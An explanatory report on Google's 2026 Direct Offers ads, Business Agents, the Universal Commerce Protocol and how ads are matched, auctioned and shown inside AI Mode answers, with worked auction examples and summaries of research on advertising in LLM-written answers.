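# Google's Direct Offers ads and Business Agents in AI search

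## What Google announced in January 2026

On 11 January 2026, Google introduced two tools for retailers, Direct Offers and Business Agents. A Direct Offer is an ad that shows a shopper a discount or other deal inside AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in prose. A Business Agent is a chat assistant in Google Search that answers shoppers' questions on behalf of one brand. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs advertising and commerce at Google, announced both in a blog post, *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (2026). Google also used the post to launch the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a technical standard that lets AI software place orders with online shops. Srinivasan calls the field agentic commerce, meaning shopping in which an AI system does some of the tasks, such as comparing products or paying for them, for the shopper.

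### AI Mode and the product data behind it

Google launched AI Mode on 5 March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States. By February 2026 it had more than 75 million daily users. It has its own tab in Search, beside Images and Shopping, and answers questions using Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Users can ask follow-up questions in the same session.

*Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the model answers a request. The model first turns the request into tens to thousands of related searches. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, those searches cover herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. Google's ranking systems fetch pages for the searches, and the model uses them to write a single answer with links. One request can replace four or five separate searches by the user. This is convenient for the user but awkward for a company that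 sells advertising, because each separate search would have produced its own results page with room for ads.

Retailers send product information to Google by uploading a product feed to Merchant Center, a Google service for managing product data. The feed is a structured list that gives each product's title, price, picture, availability and web link, plus details such as size and colour for clothing. Google keeps product listings from across the web in a database called the Shopping Graph, which supplies the shopping features in AI Mode and in the Gemini app, Google's separate chat assistant. Google's *Shopping made easier with the Gemini app* put the database at more than 50 billion listings, two billion of which Google updates every hour. Rijo's August 2026 figure is more than 60 billion.

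According to Google's *Cost-free listings for products*, new Merchant Center accounts have unpaid listings switched on from the start. These listings can appear in Search, Images, YouTube, Gemini and elsewhere. Google matches them to searches using the data in the retailer's product feed, but does not guarantee that any given product will appear.

To get a paid placement, a business sets up a campaign in Google Ads, the company's advertising system. A campaign is a set of ads with a budget and rules about whom to target. Paid and unpaid results can be hard to tell apart because Merchant Center prepares the product data for both, so the same photograph, title and price may appear in either. Shoppers can distinguish them by their position on the page and the word "Sponsored".

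Google (2025) began testing ads in AI Mode on 21 May 2025, placing them below or within the answers. In her February 2026 annual letter, *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*, Srinivasan wrote that AI Mode picks its unpaid shopping recommendations by their relevance to the query. She also described a new ad format, then in testing, in which retailers that sell the recommended products pay to be listed below the recommendations.

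### The protocol and the reasons for it

OpenAI and Microsoft both put a checkout inside an AI assistant before Google did, according to *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, using their own protocol. Microsoft followed with Copilot Checkout on 8 January 2026. Google announced UCP three days later, at the annual conference of the National Retail Federation, the US retailers' trade body.

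Google already had one automated way to buy, called agentic checkout, which it launched on 13 November 2025 (Digital Commerce 360, *Google debuts agentic checkout and AI Mode shopping features for the holidays*, 2025). With agentic checkout, Google's software buys the item on the retailer's own website when the shopper tells it to. UCP instead connects Google's AI products directly to the retailer's ordering systems.

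UCP is meant to reduce the number of connections engineers must build between AI assistants and shops. To sell a shop's goods, an assistant has to find out what is in stock, build an order, apply any discount, pass on the payment and track the delivery. Without common rules, engineers must build a separate connection for every pairing of assistant and shop, so fifty of each would need 2,500 connections. Under UCP, each shop instead publishes one machine-readable file that lists what its systems can do and which payment services it accepts. The assistant supplies a similar list, and the two sides use whatever both support. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) demonstrates the process with a sample flower shop. The assistant reads the shop's file, opens a checkout for a $35 bouquet of roses, submits the discount code 10OFF and gets back a total of $31.50. The shop remains the merchant of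 record throughout, which, according to UCP's documentation, means that it keeps the financial liability for the sale and owns the transaction.

Google developed the protocol with Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, and with Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. More than 20 other companies endorsed it, including Visa, Mastercard, Best Buy and Stripe, which is OpenAI's partner in the rival protocol. The specification is open source, so Google cannot charge others for using it. In *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*, Google justified another protocol by the need for one that works worldwide and handles the details of real shopping. Launching selling tools alongside it also makes commercial sense, because a retailer that wants a buy button in AI Mode needs an active Merchant Center account with product data in good order, and the same data feeds Business Agents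 and product ads. A retailer that adopts the free standard on Google has therefore done much of the preparation for the tools that earn Google money. By May 2026, Google was also promising, in *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), that shoppers would soon be able to buy directly from a Direct Offer if the retailer used UCP.

### What was live, what was a pilot and what was a promise

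Only part of the January package was ready for shoppers in January.

| Part | State in mid-January 2026 | Promised for later |
|---|---|---|
| UCP specification | Public from 11 January | Further capabilities |
| Checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app | Promised "soon" for eligible US retailers | PayPal, loyalty rewards, other countries |
| Business Agent | Live from 12 January in the US | Training on the retailer's data, customer insights, offers for related products, checkout in the chat |
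| Direct Offers | Pilot with selected advertisers | Bundles, free shipping |
| New product-data attributes for Merchant Center | Promised "soon" for a small group of retailers | Release to more retailers |

The first retailers with Business Agents were the home-improvement chain Lowe's, the craft retailer Michael's, the second-hand fashion marketplace Poshmark and the sportswear brand Reebok. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Merchant Center Business Agent* (2026) reported the launch on 12 January. The tool was less new than the announcement made it sound. According to Google's *Get started with Business Agent*, a chat feature had been answering questions on retailers' brand profiles since 2025 in the US, Canada, Australia and India. The January version let retailers choose the assistant's colours, greeting and tone of voice, and drew on their websites as well as their Merchant Center data.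 The help page lists further training on business data, performance insights and checkout as "coming soon", and Srinivasan's post promised similar additions "in the coming months".

Google named Petco, e.l.f. Cosmetics, Samsonite, Rugs USA and Shopify merchants as the first partners for Direct Offers. In Srinivasan's example, a shopper asks AI Mode for a stylish, easy-to-clean rug for a busy dining room. AI Mode shows suitable rugs, and a retailer can add a discount, such as 20% off, labeled "Sponsored deal". The retailer enters the offer in its campaign settings, and Google's AI decides when to show it. Srinivasan did not give the pilot's size, the price for advertisers or any results, so the announcement is good evidence of what Google meant to build but not of whether the offers increase sales.

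Sources disagree about when checkout started. Rijo writes that Target and Walmart switched it on in AI Mode and Gemini on the day of the announcement. Srinivasan's February letter instead describes checkout as "rolling out now" for Etsy and Wayfair, with Shopify, Target and Walmart still to come. Google's own dating is more credible, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) supports it. The article reported on 12 February that search specialists had begun to find the feature on Etsy and Wayfair products, though its writer could not see it yet. So for the first month, a shopper who accepted a Direct Offer could not pay for it through UCP inside AI Mode.

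When Google had only promised the checkout, Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces AI Mode Checkout Protocol, Business Agent* pointed out that it would let shoppers research, compare and buy without visiting the retailer's site. The retailer would still make the sale, but might lose the visit and the chance to show the shopper anything else.

### An ad and a merchant tool

A Direct Offer is an ad that retailers create and Google labels as sponsored. In a February letter, Srinivasan called it a "monetization experience" and wrote that a business can make a tailored offer to one shopper "without changing what they offer everyone else". This raises the question of whether shoppers end up with personal prices.

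At launch, a Business Agent was a merchant tool. Retailers set it up in Merchant Center, where Google asks for a tone of voice, a welcome message, suggested questions, colours and a customer support contact. Setup doesn't involve a campaign, bid or budget. Retailers that do nothing still get a plain version under Google's branding.

Shoppers also see the two at different moments. A person opens a Business Agent after searching for a brand by name, so the brand already has that person's attention and the assistant helps to keep it. A Direct Offer lets a retailer pay to reach someone who was not looking for it, as search ads always have. The rug shopper in Srinivasan's example, for instance, did not name a shop.

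Google blurred this division within months. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) introduced Business Agent for Leads, which puts the chat assistant inside a paid ad. In its example, a student comparing universities clicks "Chat" and gets answers drawn from the university's website instead of a form to fill in. PPC Land's *Google's new AI search ad formats reshape how brands reach buyers* described it as an open beta, a test that advertisers can join freely, for English-language accounts in the US. Retailers can now manage their offers from Merchant Center too, according to Google's *Direct Offers* product page, so the dependable test is still whether a business has paid for the position, rather than where it does the work.

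### Main steps, May 2025 to December 2026

- 21 May 2025: Google starts testing ads in AI Mode.
- 13 November 2025: Google launches agentic checkout, which buys on the retailer's own website.
- 11 January 2026: Google announces UCP, Business Agent and the Direct Offers pilot.
- 12 January 2026: Business Agent goes live in the US.
- 11 February 2026: UCP checkout begins to reach US shoppers, for Etsy and Wayfair products.
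- 24 April 2026: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe join the council that steers UCP.
- 20 May 2026: Google announces Business Agent for Leads, new AI Mode ad formats and more types of Direct Offer.
- August 2026: A new UCP release adds loyalty benefits and local fulfilment, according to Handa (2026), in *Universal Commerce Protocol*.
- 7 October 2026: Adegbola (2026), in *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions*, reports a test of a new way to add offers in Google Ads.
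- 28 October 2026: Google briefs investors; Webster (2026), in *Google's Next Big Bet Is a Business It's Never Won*, concludes that AI is earning it less per search.
- 5 November 2026: Osmundson (2026), in *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*, reports the checkout's expansion to Canadian shoppers.
- 1 December 2026: Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India*, reports that Google's help page now includes Australian and Indian retailers.

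## How ads get into AI Mode answers

### Which campaigns are eligible

Ads in AI Mode come from the campaigns that businesses already run on Google Search. A shop that sells washable rugs, for example, sets up an ordinary campaign, and for each search Google decides whether one of the shop's ads may appear with the AI's answer. The shop cannot buy a place in AI Mode directly. Three types of campaign qualify automatically, according to *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026). Search campaigns supply text ads, and Shopping campaigns supply product cards. In Performance Max campaigns, Google's software chooses where the ads appear and who sees them.

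An advertiser with a Search campaign normally lists keywords and chooses how closely a search has to match them. Exact match limits an ad to searches with the same meaning as the keyword, phrase match also allows longer searches that contain that meaning, and broad match allows any search Google considers related. Advertisers can also leave keywords out and let Google use their website or product feed to find suitable searches. AI Max, a bundle of settings for Search campaigns, treats exact and phrase match keywords as broad match and adds this keywordless matching.

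Until autumn 2026, the tighter match types generally kept an ad out of AI answers. The July 2026 version of Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, which covered only the short AI summaries above ordinary search results, required broad match or keywordless targeting. Google reasoned that these summaries answer complicated questions, which advertisers are unlikely to have listed as keywords.

The rules for AI Mode were less clear. PPC Land's *Exact and phrase match keywords gain AI Mode ads in Google test* describes a documented rule that allowed ads only from AI Max and certain Performance Max campaigns. But Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads* reports that Marvin, who answers advertisers' questions for Google, said after the company's May 2026 marketing event that broad match was enough. Her version is probably the better guide because she speaks for the company.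 The difference matters to retailers because AI Max has a mixed record. Smarter Ecommerce, an advertising software company, analysed more than 250 retail campaigns in 2025 and found that AI Max returned about 35% less on ad spending than the older match types.

In early September 2026, advertisers noticed exact and phrase match ads appearing in AI Mode. Marvin called it a "small experiment" for searches with explicit and direct intent, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Tests Serving Search Ads With Restrictive Match Types* (2026). On 28 October, Google rewrote its help page to cover AI Mode as well as AI Overviews. Under the new text, exact and phrase match keywords are eligible in both when a query "expresses direct commercial intent". Google's announcement that day linked to the page but didn't mention the change. The change went largely unnoticed until 4 December, when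 Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews*, reported that Google had confirmed it.

Google's example of direct intent is a search for "pool vacuum cleaners". A search for "washable rug" is similarly direct, so the rug shop's exact match keyword for that phrase can bring up its ad in AI Mode. For its ad to appear with a question about keeping a dining room clean with small children, the shop needs broad match or one of the automated options.

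Ads in AI Mode are also limited by location. On 28 October Google extended them from the United States to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. It planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom before the end of the year. Rijo points out that Google had chosen the same ten countries, plus Indonesia, for ads in AI Overviews in December 2025. AI Mode runs in more than 200 countries and territories and still has no ads in most of them.

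### Matching an ad to the question and the answer

Google's systems show an eligible ad with an AI Overview only if they detect commercial intent and the ad is of good quality and relevant to the query. To appear inside the overview, the ad must also fit the overview's text. Google gives the example of the question "why is my pool green and how do I clean it". The question doesn't ask for a product, but the AI's answer may suggest vacuuming the pool, and Google infers from both that the person might buy a pool vacuum cleaner.

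In Google's description, the AI's wording therefore helps determine which businesses can advertise. If the answer recommended only chemicals, ads for pool vacuums would presumably be less likely to appear. Google does not describe advertisers' bids changing what the answer recommends.

The October help page applies much the same idea to AI Mode. Google writes there that ads can appear when "a search or conversation has commercial relevance", including after follow-up questions (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). The page also excludes exact and phrase match keywords from contextual matching on exploratory questions, which implies that broader targeting is eligible. A conversation gives Google more information than a single search. AI Mode queries are on average three times as long as traditional ones, by Google's count, and a follow-up can add details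 the first question left out. In *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, Sood (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about laptops and then narrows the search to models under $1,000.

Most of the rules for AI Overviews also hold for AI Mode, with some gaps:

| | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible campaigns | Search, Shopping, Performance Max | The same |
| Exact and phrase match | Eligible for direct commercial intent | The same, after a test in September 2026 |
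| Basis for matching | The query and the overview's text | The search or conversation |
| Position | Above, below or inside the overview | Below or inside the answer; in the US, also with follow-up answers |
| Label | "Sponsored" | "Sponsored" |
| Excluded topics | Adult content, alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare, politics and others | No list in Google's October announcement |
| Separate opt-out | No | No |
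| Separate results | No | No |

### The auction

Several eligible ads often fit the same search, and Google runs an auction to choose among them. Its July page refers to its existing Search auction, and its October announcement did not introduce a new one for AI Mode.

A textbook auction, which simplifies Google's, ranks each ad by its bid multiplied by its expected click rate. The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for a click. The expected click rate is the share of people likely to click if they see the ad. Suppose three rug sellers compete for one position:

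| Seller | Bid per click | Expected click rate | Score (bid × click rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 4% | 8 cents |
| B | $1.50 | 6% | 9 cents |
| C | $3.00 | 2% | 6 cents |

Seller B wins with the lowest bid. Google earns money only when someone clicks, so C's $3.00 bid is worth little if hardly anyone clicks on its ad. B pays less than its bid. It pays the smallest amount that would still match A's score of 8 cents, which is 8 cents divided by B's 6% click rate, or $1.33 a click.

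B's price depends on A's score, so B has no reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. If B raised its bid to $2.50, it would still pay $1.33 a click, and if it bid less than $1.33, it would lose the position. If the page had a second position, A would take it and pay $1.50 a click (6 cents divided by 4%). A would pay more than B for a worse position because A's ad attracts fewer clicks.

Google calls its own score Ad Rank. According to Google's *Ad Rank*, the score depends on the bid, the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, the strength of the competition, and the context of the search, such as the person's location, the device, the time and the other results on the page. Google's *About Ad Rank* includes the expected click rate among the measures of quality and explains that Google recalculates the score for every search, and again for different positions on the page.

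An ad must also reach a minimum score. Google's *Ad Rank thresholds* explains that this minimum varies with the topic, the device and the person's location, and affects the price of a click. In the rug auction, a minimum of 8.5 cents would exclude A and C. B would then pay $1.42 a click (8.5 cents divided by 6%), even though no rival's bid required B to pay that much. Because Google sets the minimum, it can influence prices even where few advertisers compete. For a Direct Offer, Google must also select the discount.

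### Research on auctions for AI-written answers

The textbook auction sells places in a list, and it assumes that a better place increases every ad's clicks by the same proportion. If one rug seller's ad would get half as many clicks in second place as in first, so would the other two sellers' ads. All three sellers prefer first place, so the auction can assign places by sorting the ads by score.

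*Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. The team, mostly from Google Research, considered ads placed inside a written answer, where each ad suits some of the surrounding sentences better than others. The platform then needs a separate click estimate for every combination of ad and position, and language models can now help supply those estimates.

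Sorting ads by score doesn't always produce the best placement. Imagine an answer about rugs with one paragraph on cleaning and another on style. One brand's ad scores 9 cents beside the cleaning paragraph and 8 cents beside the style paragraph, while a second brand's ad scores 8 cents and 2 cents. If the platform puts the top-scoring ad in the position where it scores highest, the two ads are worth 11 cents together. If it swaps them, they are worth 16. The platform has to find the best overall match between ads and positions, which is a harder calculation than sorting.

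Ads also take clicks from each other, and Balseiro and colleagues modelled this in two ways. In the first model, the reader compares all the ads at once. Sellers B and A, who would get click rates of 6% and 4% alone, would get about 5.8% and 3.8% together. In the second, the reader goes through the ads in order and stops after clicking one. B, in first place, would keep its 6%, and A, in second, would drop to 3.76%. They found an efficient way to calculate the best arrangement for the first model, but only approximate solutions for the second.

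Dubey, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Auctions with LLM Summaries*, another Google Research team, looked at summaries in which a language model rewrites several ads. The difficulty is that the model writes the text after the auction, so the auction cannot fix exactly what the reader will see. Their solution is for the auction to decide only how prominent each ad should be, and for the model to write accordingly. In their main example, prominence means a share of the words:

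share of ad i = sᵢ^α ÷ (s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₙ^α)

Here, s is the ad's score after a discount for appearing lower down, and α controls how strongly the rule favours the highest-scoring ad. With α at 2 and discounts of 10% for second place and 19% for third, a 60-word summary would give rug seller B 31 words, A 20 and C 9. An α of 2 is the best choice if clicks grow with the square root of an ad's length, which means doubling the words increases clicks by about 41%.

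For advertisers to bid honestly in this system, a higher bid must bring more prominence and more prominence must bring more attention. The platform must also predict clicks correctly on average and charge by a suitable formula. The team tested the idea on synthetic ads with simulated clicks, so how real readers would respond is still unknown.

Neither of these designs gives much weight to the reader's interest in an answer without ads. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, build that in by letting unpaid content compete. Each ad has to bid at least

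minimum bid = value of the unpaid content ÷ relevance of the ad

so a less relevant ad must offer more money to get in. Their main test is a question about what to visit in Hawaii. The unpaid text is very relevant, with a score of 0.80, which their formula turns into a value of about 1.67. A lodging company with a relevance of 0.67 must bid at least 2.50, and it qualifies with a bid of 3. A skincare brand with a relevance of 0.49 would need to bid 3.41, and it fails with a bid of 2. Only the lodging company and an airline survive out of five advertisers. An older method, from *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), puts an ad in every sentence regardless, and in one sample answer it interrupts the sightseeing advice with a recommendation for the skincare brand.

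Han and Dai conclude that a platform can earn money from ads without spoiling its answers. Over 100 simulated trials, one version of their auction earned 1.64 units per ad, compared with 1.13 for the equivalent older method. But it inserted about two ads per answer while the older method inserted three, so revenue per ad overstates its advantage. In the version that chooses all the ads at once, their auction earned 1.07 from each of two ads, or 2.14 per answer, while the older method earned 0.88 from each of three, or 2.64. Protecting the answer therefore reduced the platform's revenue by about 19% in that test, which a platform under pressure to earn more might not accept.

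Other proposals differ in what advertisers bid on. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), advertisers bid on the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), they bid on broad types of content, and the platform estimates how well each ad would fit. *LLM-Auction* (2025) goes furthest by training the model so that bids change how likely each possible answer is, so advertisers pay to influence the answer itself. Google's ads in AI Mode have a visible label and, in the examples from November 2026, their own block on the page, so they are much closer to the textbook auction. The Google Research papers present theory and simulations, and do not describe the auction behind AI Mode.

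### Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers

In May 2026, Google announced that it would test two formats that place ads closer to the answer. In a Conversational Discovery ad, Gemini writes material for a particular search. In Google's example, someone wants an easy way to make a house smell like a spa or a rainy forest, and Gemini picks out the relevant features of the advertiser's product. A Highlighted Answer is an ad inside a list of recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip. As of September, Marvin described Highlighted Answers as a format for AI Max and Performance Max campaigns, so a retailer that prefers tight keywords may have to give up some control to use it.

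Both formats include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", a product description that Gemini writes and that appears next to the advertiser's own material. Google justifies the word "independent" by saying that its model evaluates and summarises the product information. It argues that this makes the ad more transparent and builds trust. Google keeps the "Sponsored" label on the ad.

Even if this makes the passage independent of the advertiser's copywriters, it appears because an advertiser pays for the placement, and Google benefits if the description persuades people to click. A shopper would also want to hear about the product's faults, or about a better product from a shop that had not paid, but Google promises neither in its announcement. In the same post, Google describes a related format for ordinary search results in which Gemini writes an explainer "highlighting why your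 product may be the right choice". That phrase describes sales copy and, although it concerns a different format, suggests what Google expects an explainer to do.

On the evidence in Google's announcement, "written by Google" would be a more accurate label for the explainers than "independent". Google could support its claim of independence by showing how often the explainers mention a drawback, or whether Gemini describes a product the same way when nobody is paying, but the announcement does neither. It cites a survey in which 75% of people reported faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode, but Google commissioned the survey, the respondents already used AI Mode or AI Overviews for shopping, and the figure is about AI Mode in general, not the explainers.

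### What people saw in November 2026

On 28 October 2026 Google also launched multiturn ads in the United States. These appear under AI Mode's answers to follow-up questions as well as the first question. Barry Schwartz, editor of the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, tried them on 6 November and published screenshots in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026).

In the test described in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026), Schwartz asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode listed five phones, compared them and asked whether he currently used an iPhone or an Android. Below the answer, a "Sponsored" block headed "You might consider these related products" showed four phones. Schwartz then wrote that he loved iPhones and asked whether the iPhone Duo needed a case. AI Mode highly recommended one and named two Apple cases, at $79 and $129,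 and two other makers. A second sponsored block showed four more products, including a $45.99 case from Vyrloom, a brand the answer had not mentioned. Schwartz saw more ads after his third and fourth follow-up questions.

The test shows how a conversation gives Google new chances to show ads, though advice to buy a case for a $1,999 phone is hardly suspicious in itself. The first question was about foldable phones in general, and by the second, Google could offer accessories for a single model. The page showed a "Sign in" button, so Google did not need a signed-in account to choose relevant ads.

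Six days later Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, posted two screenshots of an AI Mode conversation about golf shoes. AI Mode's answer ended with a question about sizes, widths and types of sole. Directly below was a block labelled "Sponsored", with the heading "If you're exploring these walking models, here are some options available from local retailers." Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, notes that the heading is written in the assistant's voice. It refers to the shoes in the answer and reads like the next sentence of the reply, so readers have only the label to show them that the text is now advertising. The heading's claim that the retailers were local was also doubtful, because only two of the four shops listed under it showed a location.

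Gabe's second screenshot showed more ads in a panel that opens when a user clicks one of the answer's sources. The panel contained product information from Google's Shopping Graph and paid listings under "Sponsored Stores". Another analyst counted four ad placements in a single response. Observers had first seen sponsored stores in March.

These screenshots show that such ads exist, but not how common they are. Google has published no figures on how often multiturn ads appear, and outside estimates of ad frequency in AI Mode vary widely. PPC Land reports that the web analytics company Similarweb found ads on nearly 30% of "ad-eligible" queries in AI Mode, while Adthena, which tracks search advertising, put the frequency in the United States at 5.8%. The companies measure on different bases and have not publicly reconciled their figures.

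Google's only published claim about how people respond is that shoppers click on sponsored items in AI Mode's product lists about as often as on unpaid ones. Schwartz wondered whether this would also be true of text links, which are much less eye-catching than product pictures. Similar click rates could mean that the ads are as useful as the unpaid results, or that people do not notice which results are ads. The experiments on ad labels are relevant to this question.

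### No separate opt-out or results

Advertisers cannot opt out of AI Overviews and stay in the rest of Search, according to Google's July page, and Rijo reports the same for AI Mode. Tight keywords used to partly keep ads out, but only for advertisers that avoided broad match. Adegbola reported that an exact match keyword did not stop a broad match keyword from bringing an ad into an AI Overview. Since October, Google has used its reading of the person's intent to decide whether ads appear for exact and phrase match keywords too. The only certain way to stay out is to stop running all three types of campaign.

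Advertisers also can't see separately how their ads in AI answers perform, because Google counts them together with other ads at the top of the results page. Marvin confirmed in May that this applied to both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and in November Rijo found no breakdown by conversation turn. The results for an exact match keyword can therefore mix clicks from ordinary Search with clicks from AI Mode. Those results already included inexact matches. According to PPC Land, Smarter Ecommerce calculated that by July 2026 only about 71% of exact match impressions in its European, Middle Eastern and African data were truly exact.

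In a made-up example, the rug shop pays $1.33 a click for 1,000 clicks and makes 30 sales, at an advertising cost of about $44 each. Ordinary Search produced 800 of the clicks and 28 of the sales, at $38 a sale. AI Mode produced the other 200 clicks and two sales, at $133 a sale. The shop sees only the $44 average, so it can't tell that AI Mode did worse here, and it couldn't tell if AI Mode had done better.

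Google says its reports focus on what advertisers can act on, and that it is still considering how to report on ads in AI answers. The rug shop could act on a difference between $38 and $133 by bidding less for AI Mode, if Google allowed it. Google recommends automated bidding, in which its software sets the bid for each search. That may correct some of the difference, but the shop can't check this without separate results for AI Mode.

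## How a Direct Offer is set up, chosen and shown

When Google places an ordinary ad in AI Mode, it decides which business appears. With a Direct Offer, it also decides whether a particular shopper gets a discount. The retailer sets the discount and pays for it, so whether the ad is profitable for the retailer depends heavily on how well Google chooses when to show the offer.

In Srinivasan's example, a shopper who hosts a lot of dinner parties wants a rug that is easy to clean. Srinivasan reasons that a shopper who has found a suitable product will often buy it only at a good price, so a retailer can add a discount to "close the sale".

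### What the retailer supplies

The rug retailer needs a product feed in Merchant Center, a campaign in Google Ads and an offer, such as a promo code for 20% off.

Marvin wrote on X that Direct Offers works alongside Performance Max and Standard Shopping campaigns. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026) reproduced her comments the day after the launch. A Standard Shopping campaign also builds its ads from the product feed but leaves more of the bidding and targeting to the retailer.

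Her second point was that retailers no longer have to guess who needs a discount. Many online shops guess with fixed rules, such as 10% off for first-time visitors or for people who leave something in their basket. Google's AI instead decides when to show an offer based on "shopper intent and market context". Finally, Marvin wrote that the AI will never "invent" a deal, because it relies strictly on the retailer's verified Merchant Center feed and the promo codes the retailer uploads. By her account, if a retailer uploads a code for 20% off, Google will show either that discount or none, whereas a chatbot that wrote freely might promise half price.

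Some advertisers wanted more control than that. Search Engine Journal's *PPC Pulse* collected their questions in January. Mark Preston, performance director at Herd, asked how much say advertisers would have over the discount, and whether Google could take margins and stock into account. Stock matters because a shop with 400 unsold rugs has more reason to discount them than a shop with three left. Heidi Sturrock of OMG Commerce asked what reports advertisers would get. Google still reports AI Mode results together with those from the rest of Search, so a retailer may learn more by giving Direct Offers their own promo code and counting how often people use it.

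### What Google's AI decides

Google has not published what its AI counts as intent or market context. CEW UK, a beauty trade body, writes in *Google pilots AI-powered 'Direct Offers' for retailers* that Gemini 3 uses signals from shoppers' conversations and clicks. Adegbola (2026), in *Google expands Direct Offers with AI-generated bundles, native checkout and travel deals*, also mentions browsing behaviour. A follow-up question about cheaper rugs would be an obvious sign that price was holding the rug shopper back, and rivals' prices would be an obvious part of the market context, but Google has not confirmed that its AI uses either.

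On LinkedIn, Marvin compared the format to "a salesperson negotiating a deal on your behalf", Search Engine Journal reported. The comparison fits the timing, since a good salesperson saves the discount for customers who hesitate and doesn't mention it to those already about to buy. It fits the negotiating less well, because the retailer sets the discount in advance and Google describes no way for the shopper to ask for more.

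The AI's task is also harder than the salesperson's. Google says Direct Offers are for shoppers who are "ready to buy", but some of them would have paid full price. Marvin wrote that the format is meant to "drive incremental conversions", meaning sales that would not have happened otherwise. The AI therefore has to separate shoppers who need a discount from those who merely look likely to buy. Google has not explained how the AI does this.

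### What the shopper sees

In the January version, the offer appeared in what Marvin called "a specific product view". The rug shopper would see 20% off, labeled "Sponsored deal", only after opening one of the rugs recommended in AI Mode's answer.

Google can show an advertiser's discount on a product it recommends for its relevance. Search Engine Journal asked whether the discount might also make a product more likely to be recommended. If it did, retailers would have to cut prices to stay visible, even for shoppers who would have paid full price. Google's published descriptions cover when an offer appears but not whether it affects which products are recommended.

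### What the advertiser pays

Google has not disclosed how it charges for Direct Offers. Srinivasan's launch post, the May announcement and Google's product page all describe the benefits to retailers without mentioning a fee.

A charge per click is most likely, because retailers usually pay this way for the product ads in the campaigns that Marvin named. According to Google's *About account level automated assets*, Google does not charge for showing assets, the extra information that advertisers attach to an ad, such as a phone number or a promotion. Clicks on assets cost the usual amount, and Google charges for at most two clicks each time an ad and its assets appear. That page covers assets that Google's software creates, so it is only a rough guide to Direct Offers.

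How Google charges for an offer affects who takes the risk. If it charges per click, the rug retailer pays for every shopper who looks at the deal and leaves, and Google earns more from an offer that attracts a lot of clicks, whether or not the discounted sales make the retailer any money. With a commission on each sale, the retailer wouldn't pay for shoppers who leave, but Google would still earn money from discounts that didn't help the retailer, such as one on a rug the shopper was about to buy at full price.

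### The changes of May 2026

On 20 May 2026, Google announced more types of offer and a more prominent position for them. It named Chewy, Gap and L'Oreal as brands that had used the format since January.

The simplest change was moving offers, which had appeared only in the product view, into AI Mode's answer. The rug shopper could see 20% off one rug while still comparing it with others. This gives the retailer a better chance to win over someone who would have chosen a rival's rug. But Google has less information at that stage, because the shopper has not yet opened a product, and it may give a discount to someone who would have chosen that rug anyway.

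Retailers would also be able to upload giveaways and local coupons as well as discounts. They would list the eligible products, set "guardrails" that limit what Google may offer, and use AI Brief, a Google Ads tool, to reach the right audiences. Gemini would then "construct a deal" for each search, such as a bundle of several products. The rug retailer might supply rugs, non-slip pads and a stain remover. Gemini could combine all three for the shopper who hosts dinner parties, while someone furnishing a bedroom might see only a rug and a pad.

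Google said Booking and Expedia would soon be able to show special offers to people planning trips in AI Mode. In July, PPC Land reported that IHG Hotels & Resorts would soon do the same. On its product page, Google describes these offers as exclusive hotel rates, which hotels can manage from Hotel Center, its equivalent of Merchant Center for hotels.

According to the product page, advertisers using AI Max or Performance Max can create Direct Offers in Google Ads and set "value limits". These limits partly answer Preston's question about control. Google says they keep deals active "without overspending", which could mean capping the discount on each order or the total cost of the promotion. A retailer needs both caps, because with only one, Gemini could still offer too much to one shopper or make modest offers to too many.

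### Whether the AI still "never invents" a deal

Marvin made her promise when each deal was a single offer that the retailer had written. Google's AI could either show the 20% discount or withhold it. Once Gemini assembles bundles, it can show a combination that nobody at the retailer has written.

Suppose a rug sells for $100 and costs the retailer $60, leaving a margin of $40. The retailer uploads three promotions: 20% off any rug, a free rug pad that costs it $8, and a $10 coupon for its local store. It can afford any one of these, since the discount leaves a margin of $20, the pad $32 and the coupon $30. If Gemini combined all three on one rug, the margin would fall to $2, and the retailer might be surprised by the deal even though it had uploaded each promotion.

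The promise can therefore still hold in a narrow sense. Gemini should not offer a discount that the retailer has not uploaded, or bundle a product that the retailer has not made eligible. But whether the retailer has approved each deal as a whole now depends on the guardrails, and Google has not published what rules retailers can set with them. The retailer in this example would need a rule against combining promotions, or a minimum margin for each order. Google's May announcement does not repeat Marvin's statement, and "construct" fairly describes what Gemini now does.

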